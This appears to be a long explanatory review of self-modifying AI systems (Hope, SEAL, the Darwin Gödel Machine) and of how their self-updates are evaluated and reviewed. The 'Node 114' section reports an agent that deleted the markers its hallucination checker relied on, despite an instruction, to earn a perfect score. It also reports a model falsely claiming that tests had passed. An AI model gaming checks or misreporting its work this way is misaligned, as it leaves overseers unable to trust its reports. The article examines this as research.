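Suppose brake jobs normally take 4 hours, but for four days a trainee needs 8. A fast estimate that moves halfway towards each day's figure goes from 4 to 6, 7, 7.5 and 7.75. A slow estimate adds up the four daily slopes of −4 and takes one step with a step size of 1/32, which brings it to 4.5. When the trainee leaves, the program can restart the fast estimate from the slow one and be nearly right at once. But if brake jobs have become permanently longer, the slow estimate will remain wrong for weeks. Because the update intervals are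 set in advance, they can't suit both cases.

The loss in this equation measures how badly the model predicts the text, so a block's updates respond to errors, but this is not an acceptance test. The slope gives the direction that would have reduced the error on text the model has already read, and the block moves in that direction whether or not predictions of later text improve. A model that learns to predict text containing confident mistakes well also learns the mistakes.

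### The evidence for Hope

Behrouz and colleagues tested Hope on language modelling, finding facts in long documents, and tasks that require new learning, including learning a new language, adding new classes to a classifier and answering questions about an unfamiliar collection of texts. They describe the results as promising. bayesiansapien's *Hope Architecture* (2026), a secondhand summary, gives model sizes of 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters (individual weights) and reports that Hope outperformed Transformers and recurrent networks in language modelling, continual learning and a test of finding one fact in a long text. A Google chart reproduced by VentureBeat also shows Hope with higher accuracy and lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token.

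These comparisons favour Hope's architecture as a whole, but they don't show that self-modification caused the gain. Hope differs from a Transformer in its memory blocks as well as its self-modifying component, and either could account for it. Even if the self-modifying component is responsible, the benefit may come mostly from changing weights at run time rather than from changing the update rule, as seemed to be the case for the 2022 matrix in video games.

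*Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), which announced the work, presents nested learning as a way to mitigate "or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. Good average scores aren't enough to establish complete avoidance. Every block in a continuum memory has a finite number of weights, so a long enough stream of new material must eventually compete with the old for them. Slower updates delay that competition and may make it much less harmful, but they don't remove it.

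Outside researchers have had difficulty checking the results because, according to the reproduction *HOPE*, no official code or weights exist. The reproduction has 30.6 million parameters, about one fortieth of the larger model's size, and its published recipe takes around seven hours on a graphics processor. It is useful evidence that the equations can be turned into a working model, but it cannot confirm the scores of much larger models.

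*VisionHOPE* gives more direct evidence about the updates themselves. It moves the self-modifying component into a general image network, reports that the unconstrained update made the network unstable, and adds a scheme to control the step size. A bad step size posed the same danger in the repair shop, but here the weights choose the step size.

### One cycle of SEAL

Hope updates its memories continually as it reads, while SEAL makes one change after reading a whole passage or set of examples. The model first writes a self-edit, which is text that specifies how the model should be trained. The self-edit may contain training data, settings such as the learning rate, or both.

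A training cycle needs a context *C*, such as a passage, and a set of test questions τ. It goes as follows:

1. The model, with weights θ, reads *C* and writes a self-edit.
2. A fine-tuning program trains a copy of the model on the self-edit, which produces new weights θ′.
3. The copy answers the questions in τ without seeing *C*.
4. The self-edit earns a reward of 1 if the copy answers better than the original model did, and 0 otherwise.
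5. Reinforcement learning changes θ so that the model becomes more likely to write self-edits like the successful ones.

SEAL uses the altered copy only to score the self-edit. Step 5 starts again from θ, so training improves the model's ability to write self-edits but doesn't retain the changes made to the copy. SEAL therefore has two loops. The inner loop trains a copy on a self-edit, and the outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits.

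Suppose the repair shop's model reads a bulletin about a new van whose brake pads need a special tool. It might write "Brake jobs on this van take 3 hours instead of 2" and "A shop without the tool cannot finish the job." Fine-tuning on these sentences changes the model's weights. The model then answers test questions about how long the job takes, without access to the bulletin. If its answers have improved, the outer loop makes the model more likely to write similar notes about other bulletins.

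Zweiger and colleagues first tried two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, but training was unstable. They settled on a simpler one, ReST^EM, in which the model writes several self-edits, the program discards those with no reward, and the model trains on the text of the rest. In effect this minimises

−(average of *r* × log *p*(self-edit | *C*))

where *r* is the reward and *p* is the probability that the model gives to the self-edit after reading *C*. Self-edits with *r* = 0 drop out of the average, so only the successful ones affect the weights.

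The reward also depends on the model's current weights. A note that teaches one version of the model something new may be useless to a version that already knows it. Zweiger and colleagues score each self-edit on the current model because rewards from an older version may be out of date.

### Learning facts from passages

The first experiment used SQuAD, a set of passages with questions about them, and Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. The model received a prompt to list implications of each passage. In each of two training rounds, it wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The program tested each self-edit three times, and the model then trained on the best one for each passage.

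The test used 200 other passages with 974 questions. GPT-4.1, a larger model from OpenAI, graded the answers against reference answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the June 2025 version of the paper, first when the model learned one passage at a time and then when it learned all 200 together:

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
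| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's own implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely improved the model's score. In the single-passage experiment, also training on implications the model had written raised the score from 33.5% to 39.7% before any reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning raised it to 47.0%. About half of the gain therefore came from restating the passage, which needs no learned update procedure. The other half is evidence that the model had become better at writing its own training material.

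SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 with one passage is 0.7 points, or about 7 questions in 974, which is close enough to call a tie. The comparison with 200 passages is less settled. SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)* (2025), a summary from October, gives 58.2% for SEAL and 59.4% for GPT-4.1's material, which would put SEAL slightly behind. VentureBeat reported that the team had released an expanded version of the paper the month before, so these figures may reflect new experiments. Either way, a 7-billion-weight model learned to write training material about as useful to it as material from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

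Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds, with diminishing gains after that. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model quickly settled on a style that breaks a passage into simple facts. When they asked for longer lists, rewritten passages or questions and answers instead of implications, reinforcement learning helped by a similar or greater margin. The learned part of the update procedure therefore seems to be how the model writes notes to train on. Better notes made each update more effective, but in these experiments they didn't lead to continued improvement in note-writing.

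### Choosing settings for ARC puzzles

The second experiment tested whether a model could choose how to train itself. It used ARC, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. The model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about 1 billion weights and no special training on ARC.

Here a self-edit was a short list of settings. The model chose whether to use each of four ways of making extra examples from the given ones, such as rotating or resizing the grids. It also chose the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and whether to train on all tokens or only on those in the answers. The program then fine-tuned the model with those settings and gave it the new grid.

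The model practised on 11 puzzles, with 15 self-edits for each, and was then tested on 8 others, with 5 self-edits for each. Of these 40 test self-edits, 29 (72.5%) led to the right answer, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. When the model saw the example grids but did not update its weights, it solved none of the puzzles. With settings chosen by people, it solved all of them.

These numbers are weak evidence about performance on ARC as a whole, since Zweiger and colleagues selected puzzles that the small model could solve with good settings. That selection also explains why the human settings reached 100%. Because the same human settings worked for every puzzle, the model may have learned one good combination of settings instead of learning to suit its training to each puzzle, and the experiment doesn't show which.

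### Forgetting and cost

In the experiments above, the model made one update or learned everything in a single run, but a model that adapted throughout its use would make many updates in a row. Zweiger and colleagues simulated this with a stream of eight passages. After each passage, the model wrote a self-edit, trained on it and answered questions about every passage it had seen so far.

The model's accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined as self-edits accumulated, as a heat map reproduced by The Decoder shows. The model could still make several updates without collapsing. Standard errors were about 2 to 4 percentage points, so a small drop after any single update could be chance, but the overall decline is consistent with catastrophic forgetting.

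SEAL offers little protection against forgetting because its reward depends only on answers about the new passage. A self-edit that teaches the new passage but damages what the model learned from ten old ones earns the same reward as one that teaches it without damage. Zweiger and colleagues propose lowering the reward when performance on earlier tasks falls, much like the penalty for forgetting that Irie and colleagues added to their training loss.

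Pari told VentureBeat that reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. SEAL uses reinforcement learning to train the model to write self-edits, but it applies each self-edit through supervised fine-tuning. SEAL would need a different update method in its inner loop to get this benefit.

Testing self-edits also takes a lot of computation. Each test takes 30 to 45 seconds because it involves fine-tuning a model and then asking it questions. A single round with 50 passages, five self-edits per passage and three tests per self-edit requires 750 tests, which took about six hours on two H100 processors. In ordinary reinforcement learning for language models, a reward may need only one run of a model or a simple comparison with a known answer. SEAL reduces the computation by using LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original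 ones unchanged.

### Where evaluation happens

Both designs involve a lot of evaluation, nearly all of it before the model is in use. Hope's training adjusts the starting weights so that the model predicts training text well while updating itself as it reads. The trained model also updates itself when it reads a new document, but Hope has no step that compares the new weights with the old ones and restores the old ones if they were better.

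In SEAL, the reward looks more like an acceptance test. While the model is learning to write self-edits, a program applies each one to a copy, measures the result and discards those that don't help. But when the trained model is given a new passage, it writes a self-edit and the fine-tuning program applies it without using questions to test whether the change should stay. On ARC, 11 of the trained model's 40 self-edits led to a wrong answer, and a system that applied every self-edit would have made all 11 changes.

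The training rewards also become less relevant as the model changes, because they apply to self-edits that the model wrote and learned from with particular weights. After eight updates in use, the model has different weights both when it writes self-edits and when it learns from them. Zweiger and colleagues avoid out-of-date rewards during training by testing on the current version each time, but nobody repeats that test once the model is in use.

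An operator could add an acceptance test to SEAL fairly easily. The updates are separate and infrequent, and with LoRA the operator can keep the added weights separate and remove them if an update fails the test. Finding a suitable test is harder, because SEAL's experiments relied on passages that came with questions and reference answers, and most new documents have neither. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in view. This would catch a self-edit that failed to teach the model its own interpretation of the passage, but not a misreading. If the model took the bulletin to mean that all brake jobs need 3 hours, it would probably write that in both the self-edit and the answer key, and the update would pass.

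Hope would be harder to test in this way because it updates constantly. One could save the weights before each document and test the model on a set of questions afterwards, but by then it would have read most of the document with changed weights. Testing after every chunk would slow it down greatly. Behrouz and colleagues also want to move away from separate training and testing phases, so that a model manages its knowledge continually. Such a model would have no finished version to evaluate before release. An evaluation would apply to the weights on the day of the test, and to later weights only if one knew how far they could drift.

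### What a reviewer can inspect

SEAL produces a readable record, so a reviewer can check the notes on the van bulletin against the bulletin itself and stop the update if the notes wrongly say that every brake job now takes 3 hours. The ARC self-edits are simpler, with only a few yes-or-no choices and numbers. Pari told VentureBeat that with a suitable reward a model could in principle learn to avoid training on harmful or malicious material. A person or a separate program could also check the self-edits for such material, without relying on the model's training.

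Reading self-edits is a good way to catch false or malicious content but a poor way to predict side effects, because the text describes what the model will study, while the change itself is in the weights. Every sentence in a self-edit can be true and the update can still do damage. In the forgetting experiment, the notes about a new passage did not mention the older passages on which the model's answers got worse. Similarly, a learning rate in the ARC settings is easy to read, but one usually has to run the training to find out whether it works.

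Hope leaves no such text. Its updates are numerical changes to several memories, some of which determine how the others will change. A reviewer who keeps the document and the starting weights can repeat the computation and recover every update exactly. This would show which chunk of the document preceded a change in behaviour, and restoring the earlier weights would undo the change, but neither would explain what the change meant. Researchers found the procedure learned by a smaller self-referential network very hard to interpret, and Hope has more kinds of memory with more complicated contents.

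In SEAL, the self-edit exists before the weights change, so a reviewer can check it first. Hope proposes and makes the change in a single computation, which leaves only the result to review.

### Successors and deployment

SEAL's self-edits follow a human-written template, such as the request for implications. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) partly removes this limit by having a newer model, Qwen3-8B, write the templates too. It defines a self-edit broadly, as any executable procedure a system uses to try to improve its future version. This could include arbitrary code that collects data, alters the weights or rewrites the program around the model. However, both this project and SEAL restrict self-edits to training data and settings, which a fixed procedure turns into weight changes. The restriction protects the fine-tuning program from the model and keeps the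 self-edits easy to review.

The revised SEAL paper reported that larger models were better at adapting themselves. Discussing the revision, Pari told VentureBeat that the team had not yet tested whether the skill transfers to entirely new domains or other model architectures. Such a test would be informative because a model in use would process documents much less uniform than SQuAD's passages.

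Updating the weights of a model in use would also require new systems infrastructure, Pari said. Providers normally serve many users from one set of weights. If each conversation changed those weights, one customer's mistaken bulletin could affect everyone's answers, and private details could spread the same way. Giving each user a separate set of LoRA weights would prevent this, but the provider would have to store, load and test thousands of slightly different models.

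Behrouz and colleagues described language models in 2025 as largely static after deployment, and Zweiger told MIT News that November that fully deployed self-adapting models were "still far off". Neither statement covers what companies have done since. Other features are also easily mistaken for self-updating. For example, an assistant that remembers a customer's name from last week may have saved a note in its scaffold and read it back, without changing any weights.

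## The Darwin Gödel Machine: benchmark tests in place of proof

A system can also improve itself by changing its agent code while its weights stay the same. Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) to do this with coding agents, programs in which a language model reads, writes and runs code. A coding agent can edit its own program with the same tools it uses on any other. The DGM tests a changed agent by giving it programming problems and counting how many it solves.

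The problems come from two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The agent receives an issue and the project's code, and must write a patch (a set of changes to the code). Hidden tests then check whether the patch fixes the issue without breaking anything else. Polyglot has smaller exercises in C++, Rust, Python and other languages. Most of these exercises involve writing a single file from scratch.

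### One iteration

The DGM starts with a deliberately simple agent. It has one tool for running commands and another for editing, which can only display a whole file or overwrite a whole file. Each iteration produces a new agent in five steps:

1. The DGM picks a parent from the archive, which at first holds only the initial agent.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, together with the hidden tests and their results. It proposes one general improvement, written like an issue report.
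3. The parent carries out the proposal on a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140, for a total of 200.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive with its score. Otherwise the DGM discards it.

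Polyglot has no 200-task stage, and a child must solve over 40% of the first 10 tasks before it attempts the next 50. The stages save money on weak agents. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, while 60 Polyglot tasks with a cheaper model cost about $5.

The choice of parent is random, but some agents are likelier than others. Each agent in the archive has a weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

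Here α is the share of tasks the agent solves and *n* is the number of working children it already has. An agent's chance of being picked is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the archive holds an agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four working children, one that solves 40% and has none, and one that solves 20% and has none. Their weights are 0.10, 0.27 and 0.05, so their chances are about 24%, 65% and 11%. The second agent is the most likely parent because the DGM has already tried several edits of the best one. The weakest agent still has a chance, so the DGM can continue lines of development that start badly.

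### What enters the archive and what stays fixed

The acceptance test in the DGM's fifth step is very weak. Any child that works and can edit code enters the archive, even if it solves fewer tasks than its parent. The benchmark score matters afterwards, since it affects how often an agent becomes a parent and which agent counts as the best at the end.

If the repair shop had worked this way, it would have kept every version of its program that still produced a queue, and would usually have built the next version from one that had done well. Zhang and colleagues chose this design because a search that follows measured improvement can reach a dead end, where every small change makes things worse. In their SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected them.

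The archive also limits the harm a bad edit can do to the search, because a DGM parent, unlike a Gödel machine's old software, survives unchanged after producing a child. A failed edit wastes only the money spent on testing it and one of the 80 iterations.

Much of the system is fixed, including the weights of every language model, the rules for choosing parents and filling the archive, the benchmark tasks and the scoring. The diagnosis by o1 is also outside the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues mention that an agent could in principle rewrite a training script and produce a new model, but they did not try this because of the computation it would take. They ran all agents in isolated sandboxes with time limits and recorded every change. Later systems alter some of the fixed parts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates parents by their descendants, and *Hyperagents* makes the procedure for producing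 improvements editable.

### What the agents changed

The most influential changes were to the editing tool. One let an agent view a chosen range of lines instead of the whole file. Another, which produced the agent labelled node 24, substituted a command that finds and replaces a piece of text for one that overwrites. The new command makes no change if the text is missing or occurs more than once, which prevents edits in the wrong place. Many later agents descend from node 24.

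Other changes affected the agents' workflow. One agent gained a check that rejects its patch if it is empty or changes only test files, and then starts a new attempt, with up to three attempts in all. Later agents made several attempts at a task, took earlier attempts into account, and had a language model pick the best result. The agents also wrote tests for some of their new functions.

These are sensible improvements that a human engineer might have made, and they are all readable. A reviewer can see what the text-substitution command does without running it, which is impossible for an update to Hope's memories. It is harder to tell from reading whether such a command helps a particular model, because a tool that suits one model may hinder another. Zhang and colleagues give this difficulty as the reason for testing.

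### Results and ablations

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent. Zhang and colleagues also ran ablations, versions of the system with one part removed or altered. In the first, the initial agent edited every descendant, so improvements to an agent never affected how it was edited. In the second, there was no archive, and each working child replaced its parent. In the third, the DGM always picked the best agent as the parent. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by the best agent from each version, using the subsets of tasks from the search:

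| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Initial agent makes all edits | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7%, up from 14.2%. This is a better estimate than its 38.0% on the subset, because the DGM picked the agent for its subset score, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. The 50.0% on SWE-bench may be somewhat too high for the same reason, since it comes from 200 tasks whose results also helped to pick the best agent.

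The archive made the largest difference. Without it, the system improved by only 3 points on SWE-bench and not at all on Polyglot, since one poor child agent could weaken every later version. Self-editing added about 10 points on each benchmark over a fixed editor. Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 10-point gap unless the ablations vary much more from run to run.

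However, the versions ran for the same number of iterations at different costs. The full DGM's SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs with a fixed editor or without an archive cost about $10,000 each. The full system produced more working agents, which needed more testing, and better agents tended to cost more to run. With another $12,000, the version with a fixed editor might have narrowed the gap, though its progress had already slowed.

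Zhang and colleagues also compared the DGM's best agents with agents designed by people. On the same 200 tasks, the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced by April 2025 solved 51.0%, two tasks more than the DGM's best. On Polyglot, the DGM's best agent did far better than Aider, a popular coding agent that its developers had refined on that benchmark for over a year.

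The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the agents and solved the SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI's o3-mini solved the Polyglot tasks. By February 2026, the best published score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models depend less on agent code on such benchmarks. A search that starts with a current model may therefore find less to improve. The researchers expect tools, external memory and parallel attempts to remain useful for harder work.

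### Transfer to other models and tasks

If the DGM had only adapted its agent to one model and one set of tasks, the gains should have disappeared elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues replaced the model inside the finished agents and tested them again. The table compares the initial agent with the best one from each run:

| Search benchmark | Model used for the new test | Initial agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
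| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

The SWE-bench improvements carried over to other models, and the gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was larger than with the model used in the search. On Polyglot, the gains with other models were little more than 1 point, compared with 16.5 points with o3-mini. Zhang and colleagues take both sets of results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but the Polyglot results suggest that most of the gain on that benchmark was specific to o3-mini.

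Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice the initial agent's 14.2% and almost as many as the agent from the Polyglot run. The Polyglot agent solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, against 20.0% for the initial agent. This smaller gain seems reasonable, since fixing a large project requires careful editing of existing files, which an agent can do well on small exercises without. An agent from a run on only Polyglot's Python tasks did about as well in the other languages as an agent from a run on all the languages.

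### Flaws in SWE-bench Verified

Researchers have since found serious flaws in SWE-bench Verified. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found faulty tests or descriptions in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the issue didn't specify, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't mention.

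These faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among the problems OpenAI didn't examine. The research institute Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5–10%, but by September 2026 *SWE-bench Verified*, its page for its own test results, carried the label "Flawed".

Tests can also be too lenient. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed patches written by AI systems and would have rejected many that passed the benchmark's tests. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent produces more patches a project would accept.

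OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen benchmark problems or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of a fix from memory. Four of OpenAI's example problems are among the DGM's 200, but the evidence concerns later models, so it doesn't show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had memorised them. Zhang and colleagues thought models had probably trained on SWE-bench, which was one reason they added the less common Polyglot.

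Neither flaw easily explains the rise from 20% to 50%. The initial and final agents used the same model and were scored on the same tests, so a test that no correct patch can pass lowers both scores. Memorised solutions could have raised both scores, although the final agent's better tools might have helped the model use those solutions.

Faulty tests could still have misdirected the search, because the DGM learns from failures and faulty problems are concentrated among those failures. If the DGM's 200 tasks had the same share of faulty problems as the whole benchmark, about 33 would be faulty. An agent that solved half the tasks would have 100 failures, and up to a third of them could come from faulty problems. On those problems, o1 would be looking for a weakness in an agent that may have written a correct patch.

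OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later examined it for similar flaws after the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If a system uses a benchmark as its acceptance test, people may therefore have to correct or replace that benchmark while the search is running.

### Node 114

An agent can also make a benchmark misleading by changing what the benchmark measures. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they used the DGM to reduce one kind of hallucination. When its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call as plain text. In one log, it reported that six tests had run and passed, although it had never called the tool that would have run them.

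To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code put markers around each real use of a tool. A model that made up a tool's output tended to copy the markers too, so a checking program looked for them in the model's own text. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to 1 point for avoiding hallucination, and up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model once the log was free of hallucination. The score was the average over the three tasks, so a perfect score was 2.0.

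The DGM ran for 150 iterations. Node 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest result. Its ancestors had first improved the record of tool use and then tried several remedies, including deleting claimed tool output from the text when no tool had run. These changes reduced fabricated tool output but did not eliminate it.

Node 114 scored 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The model had no markers to copy, so the checking program found nothing, although the hallucinations continued. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking: raising the score without doing what it was meant to measure.

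The researchers hid the checking program from the agent while it edited itself. Objective hacking was more frequent when they left the program visible, but hiding it couldn't prevent this case. Although the agent couldn't change the scoring function, it could remove the markers that the function relied on, because the agent's own code produced them. An independent record of tool calls, kept by the sandbox, would have been harder to remove.

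Node 114's edit does not look malicious. It replaced the markers with a neater record of each tool call, which a code comment describes as using a structured format. A reviewer who did not know what the markers were for could easily approve it. The researchers caught the problem because they knew how the score worked and could trace the result to the change that produced it.

Requiring a proof would not have solved this problem either, because a Gödel machine with this score as its utility function and accurate axioms could have proved that removing the markers was useful. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) instead lets the search improve its evaluators along with its agents, but a new evaluator must first agree with a separate source of correct answers. The agents must therefore be unable to influence that source.

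In the main experiments, o1 received the hidden tests when it diagnosed a failure, so a proposal could have included the answer to a particular task. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes by hand and found no sign of this. The transfer between benchmarks is also evidence against this, since memorised answers to SWE-bench tasks would not help on Polyglot.

### Did the edits repair the failures behind them?

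The DGM's rising score shows that the process as a whole worked, but not why. Perhaps o1 understood what had gone wrong and the edits fixed it. Or perhaps the edits helped only some of the time, and the archive kept the ones that did. In the October 2026 preprint *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He used the DGM's public logs to distinguish between these explanations.

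The analysis relies on the DGM's code choosing at random from the parent's failures when an edit starts from a failed task. Suppose a parent failed 30 tasks and its child solves 3 of them. If it made no difference which failure o1 read, the chance that o1 read one of those 3 is 10%. Adding up these chances over many edits gives the number of edits that would be expected to fix the failure o1 read under that assumption. If o1's diagnosis helped with the particular failure it had read, the actual number should be higher.

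Choosing the failures at random makes the comparison fair. If o1 had chosen them, it might have chosen easy ones, which would have been repaired more often whatever the edit did. The method is related to a 1943 experiment in which Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed that virus-resistant mutants arise in bacteria before exposure to the virus, not in response to it, and are then selected by the virus.

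The public logs cover the full DGM, the fixed editor and the version without an archive, each on both benchmarks. An edit counted if it started from a failed task and produced a working child agent that attempted the same task again. This excluded some SWE-bench edits that started from a goal the designers had written, such as avoiding empty patches. Of the 145 edits that counted, 12 repaired the failure that prompted them, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The full DGM made 76 of these edits and 6 of the repairs, compared with 9.7 repairs expected by chance.

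To judge whether such a result could be luck, Rong He used a test that works like a series of bets. Write *q* for the share of the parent's failures that a child repairs, and *y* for 1 if the child repaired the failure that prompted the edit and 0 if it did not. A gambler starts with 1 unit and after each edit multiplies the stake by:

1 + λ(*y* − *q*)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the gambler risks. With λ = 1 and *q* = 0.1, a repair multiplies the stake by 1.9 and a missed repair multiplies it by 0.9. If the choice of failure makes no difference, a repair happens 10% of the time, and the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1. The gambler then cannot make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. Reaching 20 would therefore be good evidence that edits are more likely to repair the failures that prompted them. Averaged over 20 values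 of λ, the final stake was 0.15.

The bets remain fair even though the DGM chooses later parents according to earlier results, because each failure is a fresh random draw. If reading a failure had raised the chance of repairing it by 10 percentage points, roughly doubling the usual repair rate, the analysis would have detected the effect about 96% of the time. It would have detected a 6-point rise about 72% of the time, so it could have missed a small effect.

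### Why this doesn't make feedback useless

A useful edit can repair the failure that prompted it no more often than it repairs other failures, and the test would then find nothing. The text-substitution command, for example, helps with almost any task that involves a long file, so even if o1 proposed it after reading about one such failure, it might repair the others just as often. Rong He makes the same point. The DGM's design makes such general edits likely, because the prompt asks o1 for a general improvement and the agent that implements the proposal is not given the failure. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures from two projects led to the same proposal, which was to let the editor change a range of lines.

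Still, an edit that removes the cause of a failure should repair that failure more often than it repairs a randomly chosen one, unless all the failures have the same cause. The result therefore counts against the idea that the DGM improves by correcting the specific mistakes in its logs. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) suggests a possible weakness in basing each edit on a single agent's attempt at a single task, and instead compares evidence from several tasks and lines of descent.

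Rong He also ran experiments in which the test did detect a targeted effect. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, revised its instructions after seeing one question it had failed, its response and the correct answer. With the revised instructions, the model answered that question correctly in 14 of 27 cases, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. But the revisions lowered its overall score by an average of 19 points, mostly because many of them rewrote a line about answer length and format. When the instructions contained planted errors that caused many failures, similar revisions raised the score by 5.4 points.

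Repairing a particular failure thus doesn't guarantee that a system gets better overall, and the DGM's rising score shows that a system can get better overall without any detectable sign of such repairs. These experiments used small models and artificial errors, so they can't show what o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were doing in the DGM.

### Selection among edits that don't help on average

In the DGM's SWE-bench run, a typical edited agent solved about 7 tasks that its parent had failed and failed about 6 that its parent had solved, out of 58 that both attempted. Rong He found that the score rose by an average of 1.1 points per edit, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. With 39 edits, the standard error of that average is about 1.2 points, so the true average could well be zero.

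A search can improve its best agent even if edits don't change scores on average. Suppose every edit raises or lowers an agent's score by 6 points with equal probability, and that tests measure scores exactly. The search makes two children of its best agent and adopts the better one if it beats the parent. At least one child beats the parent three times out of four, so the best score rises by an average of 4.5 points per pair. Starting from 20%, it reaches just over 50% on average after seven pairs.

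Rong He simulated the DGM on this principle, with more realistic numbers. The simulated edits had an average effect of zero, but their effects varied as much as those of the real edits seemed to after allowing for measurement error. The simulation also used the DGM's rules for parents and the archive, and the same proportion of working children. Over 2,000 simulated runs per version, the highest scores compare with the real ones as follows:

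| Version | Real run | Median of simulated runs | Range of the middle 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Initial agent makes all edits | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

Selection alone is therefore enough to explain the improvement. But the simulation's numbers came from the same runs it reproduced, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. Rong He calls it a sufficiency check, meaning it shows that selection alone could have produced the results, not that it did. The range for the full DGM is also wide enough to fit many other outcomes.

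The average edit may still have a modest benefit. The 39 edits don't rule out a true average of 2 points, at which a line of ten edits would gain 20 points even without selection. The version without an archive gives some evidence against an average that high. It adopts every working child, so its score adds up the effects of unselected edits, and it never rose above 23.3%. In Rong He's simulations, an average gain above about half a point per edit made such a low result unlikely. But that estimate depends on assumptions about measurement error, and it concerns edits made by agents that had hardly improved.

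### What self-editing contributed

If the edits were no better than chance, something else must explain why agents that edited themselves did better than a fixed editor. Zhang and colleagues argue that as an agent gets better at programming, it also gets better at improving its own program, so gains build on one another. Rong He tested this by checking whether edits by stronger agents raised the score more, and found that they did not. If anything, the gains shrank as the agents improved, although the decline was within the margin of error.

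Self-editing produced working agents more often. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts led to a working child agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the initial agent made every edit. (Zhang and colleagues give 51.3% and 32.5%.) On Polyglot, the figures were 75% and 23%. Between the first and second halves of the SWE-bench runs, the proportion rose from 43% to 55% with self-editing and fell from 42% to 23% with the initial agent as editor.

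A fixed editor has to work on programs that differ more and more from its own. The initial agent also had to overwrite whole files to change them, which probably became riskier as its descendants' files grew longer. An agent that edits itself inherits the tools its ancestors acquired, which suit the program it has to change. More working children give the selection process more to choose from, which could account for much of the advantage even if each edit is no better.

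Self-modification can increase the number of working children per attempt, which is a real but limited benefit. Starting from a 43% success rate, the increase can be a factor of about 2.3 at most, because no more than 100% of attempts can succeed. For progress to keep accelerating beyond that, the edits themselves would have to improve. The logs of one system, with two models and 80 iterations per run, don't show this happening, though a stronger model or a longer run might give a different result.

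## The Huxley-Gödel Machine and Hyperagents

In the DGM, an agent's chance of becoming a parent depends on its own benchmark score and on how many working children it already has. Neither directly measures how good its later descendants will be. An agent might solve many problems and still be hard to improve, for example because its code is tangled. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes SICA, a system in which the agent with the best combination of benchmark score, running time and cost so far always makes the next change.

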